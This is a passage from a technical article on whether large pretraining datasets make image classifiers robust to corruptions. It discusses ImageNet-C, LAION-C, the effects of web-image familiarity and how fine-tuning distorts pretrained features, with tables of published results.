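| ConvFormer-S36 | 40 | 84.1 → 85.4 | 47.1 → 41.0 | 4.7 | +1.6 |
| ConvFormer-M36 | 57 | 84.5 → 86.1 | 46.5 → 38.4 | 5.1 | +2.3 |
| ConvFormer-B36 | 100 | 84.8 → 87.0 | 46.3 → 35.0 | 5.1 | +3.2 |
| CAFormer-S18 | 26 | 83.6 → 84.1 | 47.4 → 44.8 | 5.2 | +0.8 |
| CAFormer-S36 | 39 | 84.5 → 85.8 | 44.7 → 38.5 | 4.8 | +1.7 |
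| CAFormer-M36 | 56 | 85.2 → 86.6 | 42.6 → 35.2 | 5.3 | +2.3 |
| CAFormer-B36 | 99 | 85.5 → 87.4 | 42.6 → 31.8 | 5.7 | +3.6 |

On average, accuracy on corrupted images rose by about 5.4 points, of which clean accuracy predicts 3.8. The extra gain of about 1.6 points is larger than the 0.5 points for the BiT ResNets pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but much smaller than the gain predicted by clean accuracy. The extra gain varied by architecture. ConvNeXt had none on average, while ConvFormer and CAFormer each gained about 2 points. Swin-B gained the most, but its ImageNet-1k version is a weak baseline, with a higher mCE than the smaller Swin-S (54.4 against 52.7) despite being slightly more accurate on clean images.

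The same discrepancy appears when networks of nearly equal clean accuracy are compared directly, without a fitted slope. CAFormer-S36 with ImageNet-21k pretraining reaches 85.8% clean accuracy and an mCE of 38.5, while the larger CAFormer-B36 without it reaches 85.5% and an mCE of 42.6. The mCEs are much closer for ConvNeXt-S with ImageNet-21k pretraining (84.6% accuracy, 45.6 mCE) and the larger ConvNeXt-L without it (84.3% accuracy, 46.6 mCE).

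The extra gain may not come entirely from the images. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), which introduced ConvNeXt, uses the same RandAugment and Mixup strengths for both datasets, so the overlap between these augmentations and ImageNet-C shouldn't favor either version. But 90 passes through ImageNet-21k involve about three times as many training examples as 300 passes through ImageNet-1k. The ImageNet-21k networks were also fine-tuned for 30 passes through ImageNet-1k, without Mixup.

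Differences in resolution can also distort these comparisons. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* gives ConvNeXt-B an mCE of 46.8 with ImageNet-1k at 224 pixels and 43.1 with ImageNet-21k at 384 pixels. The mCE fell by only 1.2 for each point of clean accuracy gained, half the rate when both versions use 224 pixels. The higher resolution raised ConvNeXt-B's clean accuracy but also its mCE, which partly hid the effect of the larger dataset.

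OpenCodePapers, a website that collects published results, lists three more pairs from 2021 and 2022. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, mCE fell from 43.0 to 35.8 for FAN-L-Hybrid (another attention-based network), from 41.4 to 36.8 for a ViT with Pyramid Adversarial Training, and from 46.2 to 38.7 for Discrete ViT. These drops of 4.6 to 7.5 points are similar in size to those in the table, but without clean accuracies it is unclear how much of each drop exceeds the usual trend.

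### Model size

The pairs also show that data helps larger networks more. ImageNet-21k lowered mCE by 2.6 for the smallest CAFormer and by 10.8 for the largest. Going from the smallest CAFormer to the largest lowered mCE by 4.8 with ImageNet-1k and by 13.0 with ImageNet-21k. The effect of data depends on model size and vice versa, so a single figure for either is misleading.

Increasing model size lowers mCE even when the pretraining images stay the same. The DINOv2 ViTs were all pretrained without labels on 142 million curated images. According to OpenCodePapers, their mCE falls from 54.4 with 21 million parameters to 42.7 with 85 million, 31.5 with 307 million and 28.2 with 1.1 billion. Clean accuracy may again explain much of the improvement.

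*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent comparison that covers far larger datasets, with 36 networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. It measures the attack success rate, which is the share of images a network classifies correctly at first but gets wrong after they are altered. Leaving out images the network already misclassified removes some of the direct effect of clean accuracy. The average rate covers six kinds of test, including ImageNet-C, artistic renditions, geometric masks and new backgrounds.

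Fitted separately, ten times more data goes with a 3.2-point lower attack success rate, and ten times more parameters with a 13.4-point lower one. But the networks with more data also tend to be larger (the correlation is 0.59), so the first figure includes some of the benefit of size. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore fitted both together:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=-0.46\log_{10}(\text{images})-12.53\log_{10}(\text{parameters})+137.67$$

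In this fit, ten times more data lowers the rate by about half a point, and ten times more parameters lowers it by 12.5 points. Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would lower it by about 2 points, compared with 13.5 in the fit that ignores model size.

The joint fit doesn't prove that data hardly matters. It includes no interaction between data and model size, although the CAFormer results suggest a strong one, and Zimmerli and colleagues give no uncertainty for the two slopes. The networks also differ in training method and type of training images. In separate fits for web-crawled and other datasets, ten times more data is associated with a reduction of about 4.4 points in both groups, but the web-crawled group starts about 7 points higher. Pooling the groups makes data look less useful, because the largest datasets are mostly web-crawled. But these fits leave out model size, so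 they may overstate the effect of data.

The joint figures also don't apply to ImageNet-C alone. Zimmerli and colleagues give no separate slopes for it in their discussion, but they describe its attack success rate as falling moderately with more data, and the rate for artistic renditions as falling much more steeply. They also tested two versions of BEiTv2-B, an 86-million-parameter ViT that first learns by filling in hidden parts of images. Adding ImageNet-21k to its training lowered the ImageNet-C attack success rate, averaged over the five severities, from 19.6% to 16.8%. This is a relative reduction of about 14%, compared with 21% for the average of all six kinds of test.

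Among CLIP networks with 428 million parameters, the choice of images and training recipe seems to matter more than the number of images. Two networks trained on MetaCLIP datasets of 400 million and 2.5 billion images have average ImageNet-C error rates of 28.9% and 24.9%. Two others, trained on about 2 billion images each but from different sources, have error rates of 22.0% and 15.4%. Zimmerli and colleagues credit the best result to combining high-quality datasets, although differences in training could also have contributed.

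## Whether web images already contain the test corruptions

People often post blurred, grainy, filtered or heavily compressed photos online. A dataset of a billion web images therefore probably includes some that closely resemble several of ImageNet-C's corruptions, and training on these images may explain part of a pretrained network's low error on that benchmark.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions, but pretraining on web photos may do this by accident. That would change what a low mCE means. If a WSL model has learned from millions of blurred photos, its low error on blur is good evidence that it can recognize objects in blurred photos, but only weak evidence about how it handles damage that rarely appears on Instagram, such as a fault in a new kind of sensor.

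Whatever its cause, the robustness would still be useful to anyone whose images have familiar kinds of corruption, such as blur. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected 1,000 blurry photos from Flickr to check whether gains on synthetic blur carry over to real blur. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, a ResNet-50's average error on ImageNet-C's four blurs fell from 65% to 59%, and its error on the real photos fell from 58.7% to 54.8%.

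Familiarity with the corruptions can also add robustness beyond the gain in clean accuracy, since blurred photos might teach a network about blur without making it better on sharp ones. But most of the matched comparisons found only a few points of extra robustness, which suggests that familiarity added little, unless the pretrained networks would otherwise have been less robust than their clean accuracy predicts.

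### Artistic renditions on Instagram

The same doubt arose earlier, and more clearly, about the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R. Instagram pretraining cut a ResNeXt-101's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. ImageNet's annotators were told to leave out paintings and drawings, but Instagram contains many of them. Without access to the training images, Hendrycks and colleagues couldn't tell whether renditions were new to the Instagram-pretrained model.

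They also note that ImageNet-21k pretraining, where they had more control over the data, only lowered a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 62.8%. This fits the idea that the Instagram model had already seen renditions, but doesn't prove it, because the ResNet-50 is a smaller network and ImageNet-21k has far fewer images than the Instagram set.

The argument applies less clearly to corruptions, because ImageNet excluded drawings but not imperfect photos. As *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) points out, every image carries traces of how it was taken and processed, so no training set is strictly clean. An ImageNet-1k network has therefore also been trained on some blurred and compressed images, and the relevant difference is how much more blur and compression a WSL model's training data contains.

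Instagram's filters are a likely difference. *Recognizing Instagram Filtered Images with Feature De-stylization* (2019) reports that applying 20 common filters to the ImageNet validation images lowered a ResNet-50's average accuracy from 76.13% to 67.22%. The filters therefore act as a mild corruption for a network trained on ImageNet. ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions include no Instagram filters, but its brightness and contrast changes are fairly similar.

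### Which corruptions improved most

If familiarity caused most of the gain, Instagram pretraining should help most with corruptions that are common in users' photos. Hendrycks and colleagues report the corruption errors needed to check this. In the table, "error removed" is the percentage by which pretraining lowered the error on each corruption. AlexNet's error cancels out of this percentage, so the rows are comparable.

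| Corruption | ResNeXt-101, ImageNet-1k → Instagram | Error removed (%) | ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k → ImageNet-21k | Error removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 68 → 49 | 28 | 80 → 61 | 24 |
| Shot noise | 69 → 50 | 28 | 82 → 64 | 22 |
| Impulse noise | 71 → 51 | 28 | 83 → 63 | 24 |
| Defocus blur | 65 → 53 | 18 | 75 → 69 | 8 |
| Glass blur | 79 → 72 | 9 | 89 → 84 | 6 |
| Motion blur | 66 → 55 | 17 | 78 → 68 | 13 |
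| Zoom blur | 71 → 63 | 11 | 80 → 74 | 8 |
| Snow | 69 → 53 | 23 | 78 → 69 | 12 |
| Frost | 66 → 51 | 23 | 75 → 71 | 5 |
| Fog | 60 → 42 | 30 | 66 → 61 | 8 |
| Brightness | 50 → 37 | 26 | 57 → 53 | 7 |
| Contrast | 66 → 41 | 38 | 71 → 53 | 25 |
| Elastic transformation | 74 → 67 | 9 | 85 → 81 | 5 |
| Pixelation | 61 → 40 | 34 | 77 → 54 | 30 |
| JPEG compression | 64 → 51 | 20 | 77 → 63 | 18 |

The Instagram results only partly fit the prediction. Glass blur and elastic transformation, which are unusual in ordinary photos, improved least. But defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, which should be among the most common, improved less than impulse noise, which is presumably rare on Instagram. Contrast improved most, but the WSL models' training included artificial contrast changes, so that gain may not come from the photos.

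Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, which has none of Instagram's peculiarities, also helped most with pixelation, contrast and noise. Across corruptions, the percentages of error removed by the two datasets have a rank correlation of about 0.7. Some corruptions may be easier to improve on than others, whatever the new images contain. Instagram's content most likely mattered for the weather corruptions, where Instagram pretraining removed 23–30% of the error and ImageNet-21k only 5–12%. The comparison is rough because the two networks differ in size, and the ImageNet-21k network is a BiT model while its ImageNet-1k baseline is an ordinary ResNet-50.

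### How similar training images need to be

Data augmentation offers a cleaner test, because researchers know exactly which distortions they added. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with all 512 combinations of nine simple augmentations. They then measured how close each combination came to each test corruption. Their measure, the minimal sample distance, is

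$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}=\min_{a}\left\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\right\rVert$$

Here f is the average change a distortion causes in a network's features, a ranges over 100,000 sampled augmentations, and c ranges over random instances of the corruption. The distance is small if even one sampled augmentation resembles the corruption.

For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and a network's error was above 0.6. An augmentation can resemble a corruption unintentionally. Overlaying slightly shifted copies of an image closely resembles motion blur, and networks trained that way did much better on motion blur without being trained on it. Leaving the exact test corruptions out of training, as careful researchers do, is therefore not enough to make them unfamiliar. Hwang and colleagues' objection that AugReg overlaps with ImageNet-C also applies to augmentations that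 only resemble the test corruptions.

A small share of images resembling the test corruptions may be enough to make a model more robust to them. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy images was almost zero. If this also holds for pretraining, corrupted photos could improve robustness even if they are rare on Instagram. One percent of 940 million images is 9.4 million, about seven times the size of ImageNet-1k. However, the mixture contained the exact test corruption and the correct class labels, while Instagram photos have only roughly similar corruptions and are labeled with hashtags.

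Training on a corruption also seems to help mainly with that same kind of corruption. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) describes ViTs fine-tuned on 10,000 blurred or noisy ImageNet images. Training on blur changed accuracy on noisy images little or not at all, and the same was true of training on noise and testing on blur. So blurred photos on Instagram probably don't explain the WSL model's large gains on noise.

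To test whether robustness extends to dissimilar corruptions, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new ones and kept the 10 least like those in ImageNet-C. The 10 include sparkles, a checkerboard of hidden squares and wave patterns. The researchers set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would have about the same error rate on the new set, called ImageNet-C-bar here, as on ImageNet-C. The table gives error rates in percent.

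| Network | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary augmentation | 58.1 | 57.7 | −0.4 |
| ResNet-50, AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | +0.7 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | +3.2 |
| ResNet-50, Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | +7.3 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | +7.3 |
| WSL 32x8d | 38.1 | 39.2 | +1.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7 | 53.4 | −2.3 |
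| EfficientNet-B0, Noisy Student | 52.1 | 52.2 | +0.1 |
| ViT-S | 44.5 | 41.1 | −3.4 |
| ResNeSt-50 | 44.4 | 41.6 | −2.8 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds patches of noise to training images, beat the ordinary ResNet-50 by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the new corruptions. The WSL model's lead over the same ResNet-50 shrank only from 20.0 points to 18.5. This is the most direct evidence that the WSL model's robustness isn't just due to familiarity with ImageNet-C's corruptions.

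The result looks weaker against other baselines. The WSL model's lead over ViT-S, a small Vision Transformer, shrank from 6.4 points to 1.9, and its lead over ResNeSt-50, a modified ResNet, from 6.3 to 2.4. Noisy Student's lead over the plain EfficientNet-B0 fell from 3.6 points to 1.2, though this may be due to the distortions used in its training rather than its extra photos. The comparison lacks the best baseline for the WSL model, a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet-1k. The new corruptions differ from ImageNet-C's, but some, such as sparkles, may resemble effects in Instagram photos.

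### LAION-C

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that most of ImageNet-C is no longer unfamiliar to networks trained on web images. They searched LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, for the names of the corruptions and easily found similar-looking pictures. They then designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- Mosaic rebuilds the image from small pictures of matching color.
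- Glitched shifts parts of the image and its color channels sideways.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with patches of other photos.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

The test uses 4,368 ImageNet validation images in 16 broad classes, at five strengths of each distortion. Li and colleagues evaluated 58 vision models, plus GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and compared them with 19 people in a laboratory. The table gives some of the scores, with clean accuracy measured on the usual 1,000 classes.

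| Network or observer | Pretraining | Clean accuracy (%) | LAION-C accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | Filling in hidden parts of 30 million images, then ImageNet-21k labels | 89.8 | 67.5 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B captions, then ImageNet-12k labels | 88.6 | 57.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | LAION-2B captions, then ImageNet-12k labels | 87.6 | 42.3 |
| ViT-B/16 with AugReg | ImageNet-21k labels | 85.5 | 47.1 |
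| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B captions, then ImageNet-12k labels | 85.4 | 36.4 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | None beyond ImageNet-1k | 82.3 | 33.2 |
| ResNet-50 | None beyond ImageNet-1k | 81.2 | 19.9 |
| Best person | – | – | 55.2 |
| Average person | – | – | 47.0 |

The best networks beat the best person overall, but people did about as well on mosaics and glitched images. Some of the networks' advantage on covered objects may come from recognizing the background. Li and colleagues conclude that the best networks have become better at handling unexpected images, not just familiar distortions.

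Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, about 83% of model pairs rank in the same order on both benchmarks and 17% in the opposite order (Kendall's tau = 0.66).

LAION-C provides little evidence about the networks discussed so far. Of the 16 vision models with published scores, only the AugReg ViT-B/16 had purely supervised pretraining on a dataset larger than ImageNet-1k. None of the 16 learned from JFT-300M, and a hashtag-trained SWAG network is among the extra models but has no individual score. The AugReg network matches the average person and beats the LAION-2B ViT-B/32 by 10.7 points at almost the same clean accuracy. Smaller patches may account for part of that lead, but AugReg's overlap with ImageNet-C can't easily explain the network's good scores on mosaics (46.4%, against 36.8% for the ViT-B/32) and glitched images (62.0% against 35.8%). It does slightly worse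 than the ViT-B/32 on stickers.

An earlier comparison with humans did include a network trained on hashtags. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 networks on 17 sets of altered images, from noise and blur to silhouettes and sketches. Larger training sets improved accuracy more than better architectures did. This held for BiT-M, Noisy Student and networks trained on 940 million Instagram images. A ViT-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k exceeded human accuracy on average. These averages combine familiar and unfamiliar alterations, so they can't rule out that familiarity affected accuracy on some of the sets.

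Li and colleagues' evidence that ImageNet-C is familiar is also indirect. They measured the distance between image sets' features and found LAION to be about 70 from LAION-C and about 40 from ImageNet-C. This supports the claim that LAION-C's distortions are stranger than ImageNet-C's. But the exposure argument needs ImageNet-C to be closer to web images than to ImageNet-1k's own photos, which these distances don't show. They also treat low accuracy as a sign of unfamiliarity, but LAION-C's stickers hide 66–92% of the object, which would make any image hard to classify.

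The fine-tuning test gives stronger evidence that exposure to distortions helps. After training on 336,000 images with the six distortions, the ViT-H's average accuracy on them rose from 57% to 88%. But that training focused on the exact distortions being tested and gave the model far more exposure to them than the occasional blurry photos in a web dataset would.

### Removing familiar images from the training data

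Nobody outside Google and Meta can count the blurred or noisy images in JFT-300M and the Instagram data, so researchers often assume the effect of training on them. For example, *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that vision-language models are fairly robust to common corruptions, "presumably" because their training data contains many corrupted images, but it does not test this explanation.

A direct test would pretrain the same network twice, with and without the corrupted photos. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) seem to have run the closest published experiment, in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, but they tested sketches, renditions and other natural shifts rather than corruptions. A CLIP model got 35% of sketches right when LAION contained nothing similar, and up to 69% when it contained near copies. But when they removed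 every LAION image that was closer to a test image than anything in ImageNet-1k was, and trained CLIP again, accuracy fell only slightly, so near matches explained little of CLIP's overall performance.

The same may be true of corruptions, but the method would need to change. It removes images that resemble a test image in both content and style, so it can leave many sketches of other things in the data. A network could still learn from those how sketches look in general. Applied to blur, the method would remove blurred photos of dogs similar to those in the test but keep other blurred photos. A proper test of exposure would have to remove all blurred images.

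Training on many images with a given corruption doesn't guarantee robustness to it, either. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine common kinds of image editing, including JPEG compression and changes in brightness and contrast. Although these edits are among the most common on the web, they changed the models' features enough that Liu and colleagues call the models generally non-robust, and they also lowered classification accuracy. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* may help explain this. It shows that image features retain information about processing and the camera, so a network trained on many compressed photos can evidently still represent the compression instead of ignoring it.

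## What fine-tuning on ImageNet does to the robustness

Researchers tested nearly all of the pretrained networks discussed so far on corrupted images only after fine-tuning them on ImageNet-1k. Fine-tuning may remove some of the robustness a network gained in pretraining. If so, the few points of extra robustness in the matched comparisons are what remained after fine-tuning, and beforehand the networks may have been more robust relative to their accuracy.

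In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues found that pretrained networks were most robust to natural distribution shifts, relative to their accuracy, partway through fine-tuning. By the end, the networks had lost much or all of that advantage.

### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned BiT ResNets pretrained on JFT-300M on ImageNet-1k. After every epoch, they measured effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted images beyond what clean accuracy predicts, on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. They ran similar experiments on CIFAR-10, with BiT networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-21k or JFT-300M and with six other networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k. For these, the shifted test set was CIFAR-10.1, which was newly collected to imitate the CIFAR-10 test set.

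During fine-tuning, effective robustness started near zero, rose to a peak and then shrank, while accuracy on both the original and the shifted test sets kept rising. Networks trained from scratch had no significant effective robustness at any point, although they passed through many of the same clean accuracies. Stopping training early is therefore not enough to give such networks effective robustness.

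The effective robustness left after fine-tuning depended on the test set. For one ResNet-152x4 pretrained on JFT-300M, it fell to about zero on ImageNetV2 but stayed positive on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Andreassen and colleagues don't know why the results differ.

Larger networks generally had higher peaks. The evidence on pretraining data comes from the CIFAR-10 experiments. When a ResNet-101x3 was pretrained on random subsets of JFT-300M, its peak rose with the number of images up to 32 million and then leveled off, possibly because pretraining always lasted the same number of steps. For the two larger ResNets, the peak was lowest with ImageNet-1k and highest with JFT-300M, which is larger and more varied. The smallest, ResNet-50x1, instead peaked highest with ImageNet-1k.

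Andreassen and colleagues directly measured the effect of training on ImageNet-1k by comparing networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k with and without an extra round of fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k. When they then fine-tuned both versions on CIFAR-10, peak robustness was about 1 point lower for the version with the extra round.

They tried several ways to keep effective robustness high at high accuracy:

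- **Replaying pretraining images.** They mixed ImageNet images into the CIFAR-10 training of a ResNet-18. The network kept 63% accuracy on ImageNet instead of falling from 69% to 39%, but kept no more effective robustness.
- **Reusing the old output layer.** They matched the CIFAR-10 classes to ImageNet classes, so the network didn't need a new output layer. This made no significant difference.
- **Holding the output layer near its old weights.** A weak penalty for changing the weights didn't help, and a strong one kept the network from reaching high accuracy.
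- **Choosing harder examples.** Training on only the 5,000 hardest images raised effective robustness but lowered final accuracy. Starting with all the images and gradually removing the easy ones had no effect.

All four tests used CIFAR-10, so they don't rule out that one of these methods would work for a JFT-300M network trained on ImageNet-1k.

### Testing a JFT-300M network without fine-tuning

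Andreassen and colleagues also tested a BiT network trained on JFT-300M but not on ImageNet-1k. Its output layer scores JFT classes, so they used a hand-made list that matches JFT classes to ImageNet classes. When several JFT classes match one ImageNet class, that class's score is the highest of their probabilities. The prediction is the ImageNet class with the highest score.

The JFT-300M network had about as much effective robustness on ImageNetV2 as CLIP without fine-tuning, although its clean accuracy was about 5 points lower. It learned only from class labels, without the captions or training method that could have explained CLIP's robustness. The CLIP network with an output layer trained on ImageNet had no effective robustness. Both results suggest that the robustness is present after pretraining and that training on ImageNet removes it.

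However, some of this robustness may come from the class matching. The line that Andreassen and colleagues fit for ImageNetV2 predicts that an ordinary network with 85% clean accuracy will get 75.2% of the new photos right. If a poor list of matching classes turns 15% of the network's correct answers into errors on both test sets, its accuracies fall to 72.3% and 63.9%. The line predicts only 59.7% for a network with 72.3% clean accuracy, so the network now has an effective robustness of about 4 points, even though it recognizes shifted images no better than before.

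The same thing could happen partway through fine-tuning, when a new output layer still confuses classes that the features separate well. Andreassen and colleagues point out a related effect: picking answers at random from a weak and a strong network also produces effective robustness.

But mixing standard networks can't explain everything. In the comparison, 4.8% of the ImageNet validation images were misclassified by every standard network. At its peak, the ResNet-152x4 pretrained on JFT-300M classified 237 of these images correctly, or about 10%. By the end of fine-tuning, its pattern of correct and incorrect predictions had become more like that of the standard networks.

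The shape of the curve is also partly due to how effective robustness is measured. A perfectly robust network, equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, would have an effective robustness of 2.5 points at 10% accuracy, 13.0 at 65% and 7.7 at 90%. Its effective robustness would therefore rise and fall even though the network stayed perfectly robust. Andreassen and colleagues correct for this by dividing effective robustness by the highest value possible at each accuracy. The corrected value mostly declines throughout fine-tuning instead of peaking in the middle. The loss of robustness is therefore real, since even a perfectly robust network would stay well above zero, but the rise before it may not reflect much of a gain.

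### Losing effective robustness without losing accuracy

Fine-tuning can reduce a network's effective robustness while improving its accuracy on corrupted images. Suppose it raises clean accuracy from 75% to 85% and accuracy on corrupted images from 55% to 65%. The line fitted earlier to Taori and colleagues' standard models predicts 42.5% on corrupted images before fine-tuning and 64.5% after. Effective robustness therefore falls from 12.5 points to about half a point.

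Andreassen and colleagues' networks lost robustness in this way, although their accuracy on the shifted images still rose. CLIP can lose accuracy on shifted images as well as robustness. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) trained a large CLIP network on ImageNet-1k, once changing only the output layer and once changing the whole network. The table gives accuracy in percent.

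| Test images | No fine-tuning | Output layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 76.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 |
| Sketches | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 65.4 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 72.6 | 68.6 |

Fine-tuning the whole network on ImageNet lowered average accuracy on the shifted sets by 4.8 points. Fine-tuning only the output layer lowered it by 0.8 points, so most of the lost accuracy came from changing the rest of the network. Effective robustness is the advantage on shifted sets over ordinary networks with the same clean accuracy. Fine-tuning the output layer alone removed much of this advantage, because it raised clean accuracy by 8.6 points with no average gain on the shifted sets.

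The fine-tuning settings also affect robustness. With a smaller CLIP network, Wortsman and colleagues found that two learning rates could give ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other but accuracies on shifted images that differed by up to 8 points. Someone who chooses the settings by ImageNet accuracy alone could lose a lot of robustness without noticing.

### The missing curve for ImageNet-C

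None of these experiments used corrupted images. Andreassen and colleagues left out synthetic shifts because they consider natural shifts more realistic and because several methods that help with synthetic shifts don't help with natural ones. Wortsman and colleagues also chose to focus on natural shifts. Djolonga and colleagues measured ImageNet-C accuracy only after fine-tuning, and Hwang and colleagues measured it only before and after a further round of fine-tuning on other data. There seems to be no published curve of ImageNet-C accuracy over the course of fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k.

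It is therefore unclear whether robustness to corruption also peaks and declines. Results on natural shifts don't predict this well, since Taori and colleagues found only a weak correlation between effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNetV2. Accuracy on ImageNet-C probably rises during most of fine-tuning, because its images are altered ImageNet validation photos and a network should recognize more of them as it learns ImageNet's classes, but effective robustness could still fall. In the matched comparisons, the fine-tuned ResNets pretrained on JFT-300M ended up 0.5 to 4.8 points above the line, but there are no earlier measurements to show whether they started higher.

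The missing experiment would be fairly simple, since ImageNet-21k is public. Researchers outside Google could fine-tune a network pretrained on it and test the network on ImageNet-C after every epoch. If robustness fell during fine-tuning, that would mean the matched comparisons understate the effect of pretraining data, while steady robustness would support the view that clean accuracy explains most of the gain.

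### How fine-tuning distorts features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for why fine-tuning the whole network can reduce accuracy on shifted images. Fine-tuning usually begins with a new output layer whose weights are random or zero. As this layer learns, the features also change, but mainly for inputs like those in the fine-tuning data. The output layer adapts to the changed features and then works poorly on inputs whose features have changed less.

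A tiny network shows how this happens. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ are the feature weights and v is the output layer. Suppose the correct answer is always 2x₁ + 2x₂ and pretraining has already found ideal features, b₁ = b₂ = 1. The fine-tuning data contain only examples with x₂ = 0. Fine-tuning then goes as follows:

1. The output layer starts at v = 0, so the network predicts 0 for every input.
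2. Training increases v. Once v is above zero, training also increases b₁, because both changes reduce the error.
3. The weight b₂ stays at 1. Since x₂ is 0 in every example, changing b₂ would have no effect on the error.
4. Training stops when v times b₁ equals 2. With very small steps, this happens at about v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60.

The network now gets every fine-tuning example right, but for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, it predicts 1.25 instead of 2. Linear probing would have kept both feature weights at 1 and learned v = 2, which gives the correct prediction for every input.

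Kumar and colleagues prove a more general version for networks with a linear feature layer B and a linear output layer v. If the rows of X are the fine-tuning inputs and Y contains the correct answers, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the features is

$$\nabla_B \widehat{L}=2v\,(XB^{\top}v-Y)^{\top}X$$

If a direction u is orthogonal to every fine-tuning input, then Xu = 0, so the gradient doesn't change the features in that direction. The features can change in every other direction.

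Fine-tuning causes problems because the untrained output layer starts far from the correct one, so it and the features have to change together. The layer's large initial errors can also cause large early changes to the features, but the argument doesn't depend on large steps, because the proof assumes an infinitely small learning rate. The proof also covers every moment of fine-tuning, so stopping early shouldn't solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues checked this on real networks by choosing the stopping point and learning rate that gave the best results on the shifted images. Fine-tuning still averaged 61.3% on those images, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

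### Linear probing before full fine-tuning

If a poor starting output layer causes the distortion, training that layer first should reduce it. Kumar and colleagues call this LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning), which trains the output layer on fixed features before training the whole network. Fine-tuning then starts with an output layer close to a good solution, so the features need to change much less. In the tiny network above, linear probing reaches v = 2 and leaves no error, so full fine-tuning changes nothing.

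They compared the three methods on ten natural shifts. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Original test sets | Shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

"Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution" tests ten distribution shifts, four of which are ImageNet test sets evaluated with a CLIP ViT-B/16. Full fine-tuning reached 81.7% accuracy on clean images and linear probing 79.7%, but on ImageNet-R full fine-tuning reached only 52.4%, compared with 70.6% for linear probing. On ImageNetV2, full fine-tuning was more accurate, at 71.5% compared with 69.7%. LP-FT, which trains a linear probe before fine-tuning the whole model, equaled full fine-tuning on clean images and matched or beat both other methods on all four shifted sets.

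These exceptions fit the theory, which predicts that linear probing will outperform full fine-tuning only when the pretrained features are good and the shifted images are very different from the fine-tuning data. ImageNetV2 is very similar to ImageNet, so it doesn't meet the second condition. With weaker pretrained features, full fine-tuning also did better on shifted animal photos, with 71% against 66% for linear probing.

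The measured changes in features support the theory less clearly. In the tiny network, features outside the fine-tuning data don't change. In a real ResNet-50, full fine-tuning moved features by an average distance of 0.0188 on familiar kinds of images and 0.0167 on shifted ones, only about 11% less. LP-FT moved both by less than a tenth as much. That fits its better accuracy, but preserving the pretrained features could also help in general, whether or not uneven changes are the main problem.

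Wortsman and colleagues began full fine-tuning with a working output layer, built from CLIP's text descriptions of the classes, and the network still lost 4.8 points of accuracy on shifted images. This also suggests that the starting output layer isn't the only cause of the loss. However, that layer gave only 76.6% clean accuracy before training, so it had more to learn than one trained by linear probing.

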